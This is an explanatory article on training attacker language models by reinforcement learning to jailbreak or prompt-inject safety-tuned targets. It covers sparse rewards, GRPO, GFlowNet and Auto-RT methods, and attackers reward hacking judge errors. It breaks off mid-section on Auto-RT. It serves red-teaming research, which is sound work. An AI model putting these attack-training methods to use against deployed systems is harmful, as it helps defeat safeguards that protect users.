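# Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement-Learning Red-Teaming: How a Target's Refusals Make Attacker Training Harder

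## How an attacker model learns, and why refusals leave it without a signal

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, the faults are mostly things the model writes or does, such as insulting a user, giving out private data, or following an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. Human testers find many such failures, but the work is slow and expensive, and since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to carry out the attacks.

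The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat attempts that earned high rewards. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt, and the target, which is the model under test, answers it. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a simple rule, scores the answer, and that score becomes the attacker's reward. An update then slightly shifts the attacker's internal weights to make prompts like the rewarded ones more probable, while the target stays the same. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such methods, uses this arrangement as its standard framework.

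In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia train an attacker against the safeguards around a financial-services assistant. In each round, the attacker writes several attacks for each of a handful of goals, the assistant answers, and a scorer grades every answer between 0 and 1 for compliance with the bank's policy. The reward is one minus that grade. The system then discards near-duplicates, updates the attacker and reloads it. The scorer is a language model when the goal is a policy violation, but a plain text match is enough to detect a leaked system prompt.

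In most of this work the attacker sees only the target's text replies, not its inner workings, so it can learn about the target's weaknesses only through the reward. A target that refuses every prompt earns the attacker zero every time, and the attacker can't tell which prompt came closest to succeeding. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a general overview of the field, calls a reward sparse when it is zero in almost all situations, so that the learner gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches some unknown goal. Safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions, produces this situation. It may make the target safer, but it certainly makes the target harder to test by this method, so an evaluator who sees a low success rate has to work out how much of it comes from each effect.

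### Where the method came from

The loop comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by giving a hand-written prompt to Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. Before reinforcement learning, 18,444 of half a million questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had found one pattern that worked and kept using it. This narrowing is called mode collapse.

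That 3.7% is why Perez and colleagues had no sparse-reward problem. They could first train the attacker on thousands of questions that had already worked, then start reinforcement learning. Their reward was also a smooth function of the classifier's probability, so even two inoffensive replies usually scored slightly differently. An attacker may lose either advantage against a target that has learned to refuse. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) hints at this, although its attackers were human. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red team as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while three other types of model showed no trend with size.

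Researchers next turned to mode collapse. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, traced it to two features of the method. Training rewards success, so an attacker with one good prompt does best by repeating it, and nothing in the reward encourages it to try different prompts. They added a bonus for randomness and two novelty rewards for prompts that differ from all the attacker's earlier ones, one measuring overlap in wording and the other similarity in meaning. Against two instruction-following models, the attackers with novelty rewards found more prompts that succeeded, and a greater variety of them, than the older methods did.

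Hong and colleagues also tried LLaMA2-7b-chat, a target with heavy safety tuning, and found 196 prompts that drew replies their classifier scored as toxic. At least some of these look like classifier errors. The examples they print are harmless questions, and the replies are stiff, faintly condescending explanations of why the question makes no sense. The classifier gives these replies a toxicity probability between 51% and 94%, though a human reader would hardly call them toxic. The risk of such errors grows as real successes become scarce.

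### Refusing a request and ignoring an instruction

Two kinds of attack share this training loop. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it has learned to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or a tool's output. It is meant to divert the agent from its user's task. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers of both kinds at OpenAI. They describe jailbreaking as a way to elicit severely unsafe text, whereas an injection can be used to elicit anything the user did not want, even a harmless answer in the wrong language.

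A general toxicity classifier can't detect whether an injection worked, so Beutel and colleagues had a language model answer a yes-or-no question written for each goal. For unsafe content, they averaged the same kind of verdict with a general moderation model's score.

The safety training differs too. To resist jailbreaks, a model learns to decline certain requests from its user, whereas to resist injections it learns to ignore instructions, even harmless ones, because of where they appear, and to continue with the user's task. The agent may therefore produce no refusal and carry on as if the planted text were not there. A model trained well against one kind of attack is not necessarily good at resisting the other.

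Researchers report results for both jailbreaks and injections as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, but they define success differently. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of jailbreaks, counts a success when a classifier built for the HarmBench collection of harmful requests labels the target's answer harmful. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of injections, counts a success when the agent carries out the planted task. It uses AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. It also reports ASR@10, the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which can be far higher than the single-attempt rate. A jailbreak rate of 45% and an injection rate of 45% therefore measure different things, and no ranking of targets should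 mix them. The distinction matters much less for training the attacker, because a failed attempt earns zero under either definition.

### What the training maximises

Hong and colleagues write the basic objective, before their novelty terms, as the expected value of

R(y) − β · KL(attacker, reference)

R(y) is the judge's score for the target's answer y. The reference is a fixed language model, usually the attacker as it was before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over texts the attacker writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's probability for the text to the reference's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the attacker often writes text that the reference would almost never produce. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes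 this divergence.

The KL penalty keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary language, because gibberish that happens to trigger a bad reply is a poor guide to what users will encounter. Perez and colleagues also used it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single prompt. It does both jobs imperfectly. The weakest penalty they tried produced their 40% result, but also the many prompts about invisible people. Hong and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made prompts more varied but less successful. Still, Zheng and colleagues removed and varied the parts of several such systems and concluded that the KL term was essential.

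The objective says what to maximise and leaves open how to apportion credit among individual attempts. Older systems trained a second network, a critic, to predict the reward, and credited each attempt with the difference between what it earned and what the critic expected. For large language models a critic roughly doubles the time and memory that training takes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper scheme called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and most recent attackers use it or a close relative. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task, often about eight according to Murphy, and compares them with one another:

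advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size.

If one prompt in a group of eight succeeds under a pass-or-fail judge, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard deviation over the whole group, which here gives about 0.331. The successful prompt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the attacker strongly towards the prompt that worked and weakly away from each of the other seven.

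If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and standard deviation. The formula then divides zero by zero, which is undefined, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. The same happens when all eight succeed.

Only the KL penalty then still affects the attacker's updates. In the update rule that *DeepSeekMath* derives, the update for each word-piece is weighted by the advantage plus a term that depends on how far the attacker and the reference disagree about it. When the advantage is zero, the remaining term pulls the attacker back towards the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so that term is zero too. An attacker that never succeeds therefore stays where it began, or drifts back there if something else has moved it. Going back to a critic would not help much,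 because a critic trained only on zero rewards learns to predict zero, which again leaves no difference between earned and expected reward.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Murphy notes that very easy and very hard tasks produce groups with little spread, and that dividing by a small number can make training unstable. Some researchers drop the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that groups with many failures and a few successes then count for less, though they may hold the most valuable lessons. In the group of eight, the lone success would fall from +2.65 to +0.875. In a group split four and four, each success would only fall from +1 to +0.5. Dropping the division is therefore unattractive for an attacker facing a well-defended target, because nearly every useful group looks like the first.

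### How often a group is of any use

How likely is it that a group contains the mixture GRPO needs? Yin and colleagues, in *Climbing the Hill*, which appeared in September 2026, call a group informative if it holds at least one success and at least one failure, and their formula for the chance of getting one is short. Let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and K the number of attempts in the group. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^K, and all of them succeed with probability s^K. Every other outcome is informative, so the chance is

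1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

For groups of eight this gives the following figures. The last column divides eight by the chance in the middle one.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of eight is informative | Average attempts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 3.7% | 26% | 31 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

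The second row is the rate at which Gopher's chatbot failed in 2022, before the attacker had learned anything. GRPO did not exist yet, but if Perez and colleagues had used it, about a quarter of the groups would have been informative from the start of training. At a success rate of one in a thousand, more than 99 groups in 100 are uninformative, and each of those still requires eight calls to the target and eight to the judge.

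When s is small, using larger groups barely changes how many informative groups the attacker gets from a given number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raises the share of informative groups from 0.8% to about 6%. But each group then takes eight times as many attempts, so the attacker still gets about one informative group per thousand attempts. The number of informative groups is close to the number of successes, and regrouping the attempts does not produce more successes.

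Using the average success rate can also overestimate the share of informative groups. Yin and colleagues instead apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time on 2% of its tasks and never on the rest. Its overall success rate is 1%, which corresponds to 7.7% informative groups in the table. But nearly every group on the easy tasks is informative and none of the others are, so the actual share is about 2%. Because the formula's curve is concave, uneven success always yields fewer informative groups than the formula gives for the average rate. Success rates seem likely to vary between tasks, since some harmful requests are much closer than others to things a model will readily discuss.

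### Rare successes, no successes, and a flat score

Researchers tend to put several different troubles under the heading of sparse reward, and the remedies for one can be useless against another.

When successes are rare but do occur, the attacker has too little to learn from. It may settle on the few prompts that worked and stop exploring, which is the entropy collapse that *PISmith* is designed to prevent. The judge's errors also matter most when successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is one in a thousand and the judge wrongly passes one failure in a hundred. Roughly ten out of every eleven rewarded attempts are then mistakes, and GRPO gives each mistake the same +2.65 as a real success. Liu and colleagues reviewed a set of cases in which their judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had credited violations of the bank's policy that had not taken place. An attacker that learns to produce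 such cases is reward hacking, which means it scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

In the extreme case, called a cold start, the untrained attacker finds no successes within its budget of attempts. Yin and colleagues encountered this when they trained attackers directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They tried two existing methods designed for sparse rewards, *PISmith* and the earlier RL-Hammer, and both ended with an ASR@10 of 0%. Giving extra weight to successes does not help when the attacker has none, so Yin and colleagues used easier targets for the early training.

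Whether a cold start occurs depends as much on the number of attempts as on the target. If the true success rate is one in ten thousand, an attacker has about a 61% chance of seeing no success in 5,000 attempts. Another run of the same length might find one and begin to learn. A run with no successes therefore doesn't show whether the target never fails or fails too rarely for this attacker to find in that many attempts. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if no test case elicits harm, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". An attacker that has learned nothing keeps testing the distribution it started with, but a determined human adversary has no reason to stay within it.

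Instead of pass or fail, the judge can award any score between 0 and 1, so that an answer that engages with part of a request earns more than a flat refusal. Liu and colleagues use graded scores for this reason. They also note that some systems block requests at an input filter before the model sees them, and that if blocked and refused requests get the same score, the score won't reflect the attacker's progress against the filter. But grades help only if the answers differ in a way the judge can measure. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' scheme, refusals score close to zero, so eight polite refusals will get identical or nearly identical scores.

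Rewards that are nearly but not exactly equal cause a problem in GRPO, because it divides by their standard deviation. Suppose seven refusals score 0.02 and the eighth scores 0.03. The standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the eighth prompt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete success among seven complete failures. If the extra 0.01 reflects a slight softening of the target, this gives the attacker a useful signal. If it is only noise in the judge's scoring, the attacker takes a full-sized step in a random direction. Liu and colleagues discard groups whose rewards have almost no spread, and they add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the advantage in this example falls from 2.65 to less than 0.09, while a real success among seven failures keeps an advantage of about 2. The constant also shrinks the advantage when a tiny softening is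 real.

### When fluency and novelty take over

Few attackers train on the safety score alone. Zheng and colleagues use a gibberish detector to keep prompts readable, Hong and colleagues reward novelty, and Perez and colleagues reduce the reward for any output without a question mark. Murphy divides these additions into two types. Reward shaping adds a designer's prior ideas about what progress looks like, and intrinsic reward encourages exploration regardless of the outcome. Intrinsic reward does not depend on the judge, as Zheng and colleagues observe, so the attacker still receives it when the safety score is zero.

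This sometimes helps, but it can also give a minor reward term too much influence. Suppose the total reward is the safety score plus w times a fluency score, with w set to 0.01 so that fluency can never outweigh a successful attack. In a group where every prompt fails, all the safety scores are 0, so each prompt's reward differs from the group mean by w times its difference in fluency. The standard deviation of the rewards is w times the standard deviation of fluency, so dividing the difference by the standard deviation cancels w. The most fluent prompt gets the same large advantage it would have had if fluency were the only reward.

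A small weight on fluency therefore limits its influence in the informative groups but has no effect in the rest. At a success rate of one in a thousand, about 125 groups train the attacker only in fluency for each group that trains it to attack. Constants like the one Liu and colleagues add would reduce the effect. Dropping the division would make the steps smaller, but they would still favour fluency, because nothing else in the reward varies in the uninformative groups. The most fluent prompt is quite often an ordinary, harmless question that no target would refuse and no judge would flag, so the training may well make a first success less likely.

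Novelty works a little differently as a reward, because a prompt stops being novel once the attacker has tried it. An attacker rewarded for novelty therefore keeps trying new prompts, which may expose a weakness in the target but may equally well yield an endless supply of new and harmless text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the weight on novelty needs tuning, possibly for each model or task, to keep novelty from dominating the training.

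When training adds several rewards together before dividing by the spread of the total, the rewards that vary more dominate. A safety grade with a spread of 0.02 has little effect beside a fluency score with a spread of 0.2. *GDPO* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them, so that small differences in safety still count. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this method for their attackers. But if the safety score does not vary at all, rescaling leaves it at zero, and the other rewards again determine the update alone.

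Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on those other rewards for a signal early in training, while successes are scarce. One of them grades whether the attacker's prompt is coherent and pursues the assigned objective, so it is at least related to attacking. Whether an added reward helps or distracts depends on that relation. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing program that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. One known form of shaping avoids this by making the bonuses add up to the same constant whatever the learner does, so the best strategy stays the best. A bonus for fluent or novel prompts has no such guarantee, because some finished prompts receive a larger bonus than others. This may never matter on targets without much safety tuning, since real successes occur often enough to correct the attacker's course. Heavily tuned targets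 produce fewer successes to correct it. Even with novelty rewards, Hong and colleagues drew fewer toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat than from Dolly-v2-7B, a model not trained on human preferences.

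## Five targets from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1: the GFlowNet experiments

The effect of safety tuning on an attacker's training is easiest to see when the same attackers are used against targets with and without it. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind, with five targets. Two of them, Dolly-v2-7b and an instruction-following version of GPT-2, had little or no safety tuning. The other three, Google's Gemma-2b-it and Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had been trained to refuse. All five are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest. It is still worth working out why some of the attackers failed, because the paper's explanation is brief and later experiments only partly support it.

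In most of the experiments, the attacker was the smallest GPT-2. Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,003 toxic prompts from two public collections, then trained it further in several ways. REINFORCE, the simplest method, makes each prompt more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. "PPO with novelty" is Hong and colleagues' method, which builds on PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a critic. Lee and colleagues' own method starts from a GFlowNet, which has a different training goal. For comparison, they also tested the fine-tuned attacker without reinforcement learning and a GPT-2 that saw five example prompts before writing its own.

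The GFlowNet experiments sampled 10,000 prompts per method for each target and counted a prompt as toxic if the judge put the probability of a harmful reply above 50%. Diversity was the average cosine distance between pairs of prompts, computed on vectors that represent the prompts' meaning. This distance is close to 0 when the prompts are nearly identical.

### Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward

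A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a pure reward maximiser would always write the first.

Lee and colleagues define the reward for a prompt x as

R(x) = S(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

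S(x) is the judge's toxicity score, averaged over several of the target's replies, and p_ref(x) is the probability that a fixed reference model would write the prompt. The second factor keeps prompts fluent, as the KL penalty does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The two constants β and γ are temperatures, which set how sharply the reward distinguishes between high and low values of each factor. (This β is not the KL coefficient, although it has a similar effect.)

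Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 for toxicity and another scores 0.01. At β = 1 the first has 90 times the toxicity factor of the second. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 90^10, or about 10^19. A ratio this large is reasonable because p_ref(x), the product of the probabilities of all the words in the prompt, also varies enormously. One or two unusual words can make a prompt hundreds of times less probable, enough to cancel a 90-fold advantage. At β = 1 the attacker would therefore learn mostly to write fluent text.

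A very low temperature causes the opposite problem. At β = 0.1, the rewards for two successful prompts that score 0.9 and 0.8 differ about threefold, so the attacker should still write both. At β = 0.01, the rewards differ about 130,000-fold, and sampling in proportion to reward is almost the same as always choosing the best prompt.

The attacker learns these proportions by minimising the trajectory balance loss:

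(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Here p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when p(x) = R(x)/Z, meaning that the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward. Nobody can compute Z directly, so the training procedure learns an estimate of it along with the attacker. If the estimate is too high, every prompt appears to have too much probability, and the updates lower all of their probabilities together.

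In theory, reward maximisation with a KL penalty has a similar solution. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* that the ideal attacker under that objective also spreads its probability across prompts, in proportion to the reference model's probability for each prompt times an exponential of the reward. In practice, such training tends to collapse onto a few prompts, and it needs fresh prompts from the current attacker at every step. The trajectory balance loss works for any prompt, no matter who wrote it or when, so the trainer can store a success in a buffer and reuse it many times, which helps when successes are scarce.

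Before the first success, a GFlowNet has no more information about which prompts work than other methods do. If every prompt scores 0.01, the toxicity factor is the same for all of them, and the estimate of Z absorbs it. Prompts then differ only in fluency, so the attacker learns to imitate the reference model. When it finds a prompt that scores 0.9, that prompt's log reward at β = 0.1 is about 45 higher than that of an equally fluent failure. Squaring this difference gives a loss of about 2,000. The resulting update strongly favours the new prompt, and would be equally strong if the judge had scored it wrongly.

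### Refitting the attacker to its successes

Lee and colleagues tried a range of values for β and found none that worked well. The GFlowNet either reached a high toxicity rate but lost much of its diversity, or stayed diverse but produced few toxic prompts.

Lee and colleagues solved this with a second stage. While the GFlowNet trains, the system saves each prompt whose toxicity score and fluency both exceed set thresholds. It then fits the initial attacker, rather than the trained one, to the saved prompts by supervised learning. All the saved prompts count equally, so a prompt scoring 0.9 no longer counts far more than one scoring 0.8. With refitting, the attacker stayed effective and diverse across the values of β they tried.

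With refitting, the GFlowNet has to find many different successful attacks at some point during training, but it need not still be generating them at the end. Refitting is also quick because it needs no replies from the target. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, GFlowNet training took about 42 hours and refitting another two, compared with 103 hours for PPO with novelty and 127 for REINFORCE.

The saved prompts are also useful for other targets. Lee and colleagues rescored the prompts from the Gemma-2b-it run using five other models' replies, then refitted the attacker to the prompts that passed. This gave higher toxicity rates than using the Gemma attacker unchanged, without another round of GFlowNet training.

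### What happened on the tuned targets

Against GPT-2 and Dolly, the GFlowNet without refitting produced prompts that were both toxic and diverse. PPO with novelty also found effective prompts, but they were less varied. Against the three tuned targets, the GFlowNet's toxicity rate dropped sharply.

For Gemma-2b-it, Lee and colleagues report averages over five sets of 1,024 prompts. They sent the same prompts to ten other models to measure transfer, meaning success without further training. The table shows the results for Gemma-2b-it and three of the ten.

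| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Gemma-7b-it | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no reinforcement learning | 3.94% | 0.17% | 1.22% | 6.26% |
| Five examples, no training | 18.31% | 8.13% | 24.89% | 25.48% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
| PPO with novelty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 5.15% | 14.74% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet with refitting | 85.16% | 27.39% | 67.84% | 66.63% |

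REINFORCE has the highest success rate on Gemma-2b-it, 98.45%, but its prompts were almost identical. It had found one weakness, and the rate measures how reliably that one prompt works. The prompt also worked on the Mistral model but failed completely on the other nine. An evaluator who saw only the success rate would consider REINFORCE the best attacker in the table, although it found less than the refitted GFlowNet, whose prompts transferred to all ten models at rates between 23% and 77%.

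The gap between methods was even wider on Llama-2-7b-chat. In more than four days of training, PPO with novelty produced no prompts that met the thresholds for saving, so no attacker could be refitted. The GFlowNet collected 9,021 such prompts, and the attacker refitted to them reached a toxicity rate of 62.71%. About 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained on this target also drew harmful replies from GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model not used in the training.

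Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not fit a simple division between tuned and untuned targets. PPO with novelty had moderate success against it in both toxicity and diversity, but far less than the refitted GFlowNet, which reached 81%. Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama-3.2-1B as the attacker raised that figure to 93%.

Lee and colleagues also used the attacks for defence. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2b-it per method to refuse the prompts that method had found, then attacked every copy again. The refitted GFlowNet succeeded 81% to 92% of the time against copies trained on the other methods' prompts, but only 3.75% of the time against the copy trained on its own prompts. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that GFlowNet attackers still settle on a few easy kinds of attack, so in *Active Attacks* they repeated the cycle of attacking and fine-tuning.

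### Was the reward too sparse?

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that sparse reward causes the GFlowNet's drop on the tuned targets. This is reasonable, but their results make sparse reward a less plausible explanation for the failure of PPO with novelty on Gemma than on Llama-2.

Before this training began, the fine-tuned attacker already succeeded on 3.94% of its attempts against Gemma-2b-it, though an appendix to the paper gives the rate as 14.99%. Even the lower figure is slightly above the 3.7% at which Perez and colleagues started in 2022, and their reinforcement learning worked. At 3.94%, more than a quarter of groups of eight attempts would be informative. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the starting rate was 0.17%, so only about 1.4% of groups would be informative. Scarce successes could plausibly stop an attacker from learning against Llama, but they seem a weak explanation for why the method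 ended at zero on Gemma.

REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GFlowNet, was trained against the same targets and found a highly toxic prompt for Llama-2 as well as for Gemma. This is further evidence that reward was rare at worst.

PPO with novelty also finished below its starting point of 3.94%. If the attacker had only lacked feedback from the judge, it should have stayed near that figure. Something else in the reward must have moved it, most likely the bonuses for novelty and randomness. *Auto-RT* (2025) describes such a drift towards the other reward terms when the safety score gives no guidance for long enough. A badly tuned novelty weight, a risk Hong and colleagues had acknowledged, could therefore explain some of the failure, and a different weight might have made the method work.

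Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested PPO without the novelty bonus in *Stable-GFlowNet*, using another target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by meaning to count distinct attacks. Their starting attacker succeeded only 0.23% of the time, almost as rarely as the one facing Llama-2. PPO without the bonus still reached a 91.70% success rate, with three distinct attacks. Adding the bonus cut the rate to 36.75%, and PPO found four distinct attacks. A GFlowNet without refitting, run with Lee and colleagues' released code, reached 93.75% and found about 18.

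An attacker can therefore succeed despite a very low starting rate, and on this target the novelty bonus did far more harm than good. But the comparison with Llama-2 is loose, because Kwon and colleagues used an attacker about ten times the size of the smallest GPT-2, and their target may have had weaknesses that were easier to exploit once found.

Lee and colleagues scored GPT-2 and Dolly with a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, but switched to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, for the three tuned targets because the RoBERTa classifier was scoring refusals as toxic. The fall in success from the untuned to the tuned targets could therefore reflect the change of judge as well as the change of target. If the RoBERTa classifier also overrated the toxicity of Dolly's replies, the attackers there were rewarded too often. Running Llama Guard on the Dolly experiments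 would show how much of the fall remains with the same judge.

Kwon and colleagues reject the sparsity explanation more directly. They argue that a toxicity classifier gives plenty of feedback, but much of it is wrong. They report that classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3. At β = 0.1, gibberish that scores 0.25 has a toxicity factor about 10^14 times that of a refusal that scores 0.01, so only the fluency factor prevents the attacker from learning to write gibberish. They compared three runs with the same loss. Without the fluency factor, the GFlowNet exploited the gibberish scores and found no real attacks. With the factor, it found 14 distinct attacks, and with a rule that rejected prompts only for their least likely words, it found 67.

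These results show that noise and the choice of fluency term matter a great deal. They don't rule out sparsity, because a judge can give every reply a slightly different score even when almost none are harmful. The rewards for an attacker trained against Llama-2 may well have been both noisy and sparse.

A third explanation is that Z is estimated poorly. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined FlowRL, a related method that trains a small network to predict Z for each task. The network starts from random values and gets only a few hundred updates. In their mathematics experiments, replacing its output with random noise left average accuracy about the same, at 36.2% against 35.6%. FlowRL failed to converge on red teaming, where they say rewards are sparser and noisier than in mathematics. Their version, which estimates Z from the current group of attempts, trained stably and reached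 an average success rate of 79.5% on HarmBench.

Lee and colleagues learned Z differently, so this evidence applies only indirectly to their results. Kwon and colleagues ran a closer test, replacing the trajectory balance loss with one that compares pairs of prompts, which makes Z cancel out. The number of distinct attacks rose from 67 to 108, but the success rate fell from 85.8% to 82.9%. A poor estimate of Z may therefore help explain why GFlowNet attackers become repetitive, but it does little to explain a success rate of only 11.57%.

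The temperature and the attacker's size may explain more of that figure. Bartoldson and colleagues report a result for a GFlowNet without refitting, which used Llama-3.2-1B to attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All of its prompts were toxic, but their average cosine distance was only 0.32, compared with 0.83 for the refitted attacker of the same size. A GFlowNet can reach a very high success rate on a tuned target, then, but with less varied prompts. The 11.57% on Gemma came from a much smaller attacker at one balance between success rate and variety, so it is a poor measure of how well Gemma's refusals held.

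Bartoldson and colleagues propose searching more to overcome sparse reward. They ran many copies of the attacker in parallel, all adding prompts to a shared buffer, and cut training time on the Llama pair from 37.4 hours on one GPU to 5.7 hours on eight. With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, going from 4 GPUs to 64 raised the toxicity rate from 94.5% to 97.6% and also increased diversity. But successes against GPT-2 were never rare, so this result is weak evidence of whether a larger search would have helped PPO with novelty against Llama-2.

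## Rewarding success on a weakened copy of the target: Auto-RT

Searching longer finds more successes, but each one still takes as many attempts as before. Another approach is to give the attacker partial credit for prompts that nearly work. These near misses are hard to identify because refusals look much alike. In *Auto-RT*, which appeared in January 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Ant Group also send every prompt to a copy of the target that they have made less safe. If the target refuses and the copy complies, the attacker gets partial credit.

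Auto-RT reports that successful prompts became harder to find as targets became better aligned. Its attacker has two parts, both built on the open model Vicuna-7B. One writes a strategy, meaning a general instruction for rewording requests, and the other applies it to a particular harmful request from HarmBench. Only the strategy writer is trained, using PPO. Its search is harder than most because one successful strategy is a poor guide to others. Prompts aimed at a single request tend to resemble one another, so a success suggests where to look for the next, but strategies have less in common.

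### Partial credit for breaking the copy

The judge, Llama Guard 2, marks each reply as safe (0) or harmful (1), and the reward is the sum of the marks for the copy and the target. A prompt scores 0 if the copy refuses, 1 if only the copy gives a harmful answer, and 2 if both do.

This scoring assumes that any prompt that gets past the target also gets past the copy. The team reports that this held in most cases. When a prompt gets past the target but not the copy, the final formula gives a reward of 0 even though the attack succeeded.

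Suppose one attempt in a thousand breaks the target and one in ten breaks the copy. If the attacker trained with GRPO in groups of eight, 0.8% of groups would be informative about the target and 57% about the copy. If the assumption holds, every prompt that breaks the target also breaks the copy, so one in a hundred of the prompts that break the copy also breaks the target. An attacker that has learned to break the copy every time would then break the target ten times as often as before, provided its prompts are a fair sample of those that break the copy.

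The gain depends on how weak the copy is. A copy that behaves exactly like the target only doubles every reward, and one that never refuses adds the same extra point to every prompt. Neither gives the attacker new information, so a useful copy has to fall between the two.

### Why the extra point can mislead

Partial credit is a form of reward shaping, and shaping can teach the wrong lesson, as with Murphy's football program that learned to touch the ball over and over. The standard protection is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state of the task a number, its potential Φ, and pays the learner for changes in it. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

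F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1 and the football program's potential is 1 when it has the ball and 0 otherwise, winning the ball adds 1 and losing it subtracts 1, so the program gains nothing by doing both repeatedly. The intermediate potentials then cancel over a whole game, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other added reward may change it unless the designer can assume more about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual steps may still earn very different bonuses, because only the total from a given starting state has to be the same for every policy.

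*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that in tasks that end, the best policy can change if final states have different potentials, because the learner may come to prefer an ending for its potential. The usual remedy is an additional condition that every final potential be zero, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states.

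This condition is very restrictive for an attacker that writes one strategy, collects its reward and stops. A potential could reward a promising half-written strategy, but the bonus would be subtracted when the attacker finished. All finished strategies that fail must get the same total reward, so no bonus with this guarantee can give a near miss a higher total than a hopeless attempt. Auto-RT's extra point does give near misses a higher total, and the team acknowledges that their reward does not have the form of a potential function.

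The reward can favour a less effective strategy when strategies work only some of the time. A strategy that broke the target on 10% of requests and the copy on 90% would earn an average reward of 1.0, while one that broke the target on 30% and the copy on 60% would earn 0.9. Training would favour the first, although the second is three times as effective against the target. A strategy that always broke both models would still earn the maximum of 2, but the attacker is unlikely to find one against a well-defended target, so it has to choose among imperfect strategies.

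### Choosing a copy that is weak but still coherent

The choice of copy therefore matters a lot. The team makes a series of copies, each less safe than the last, and selects one with a measure they call the First Inverse Rate.

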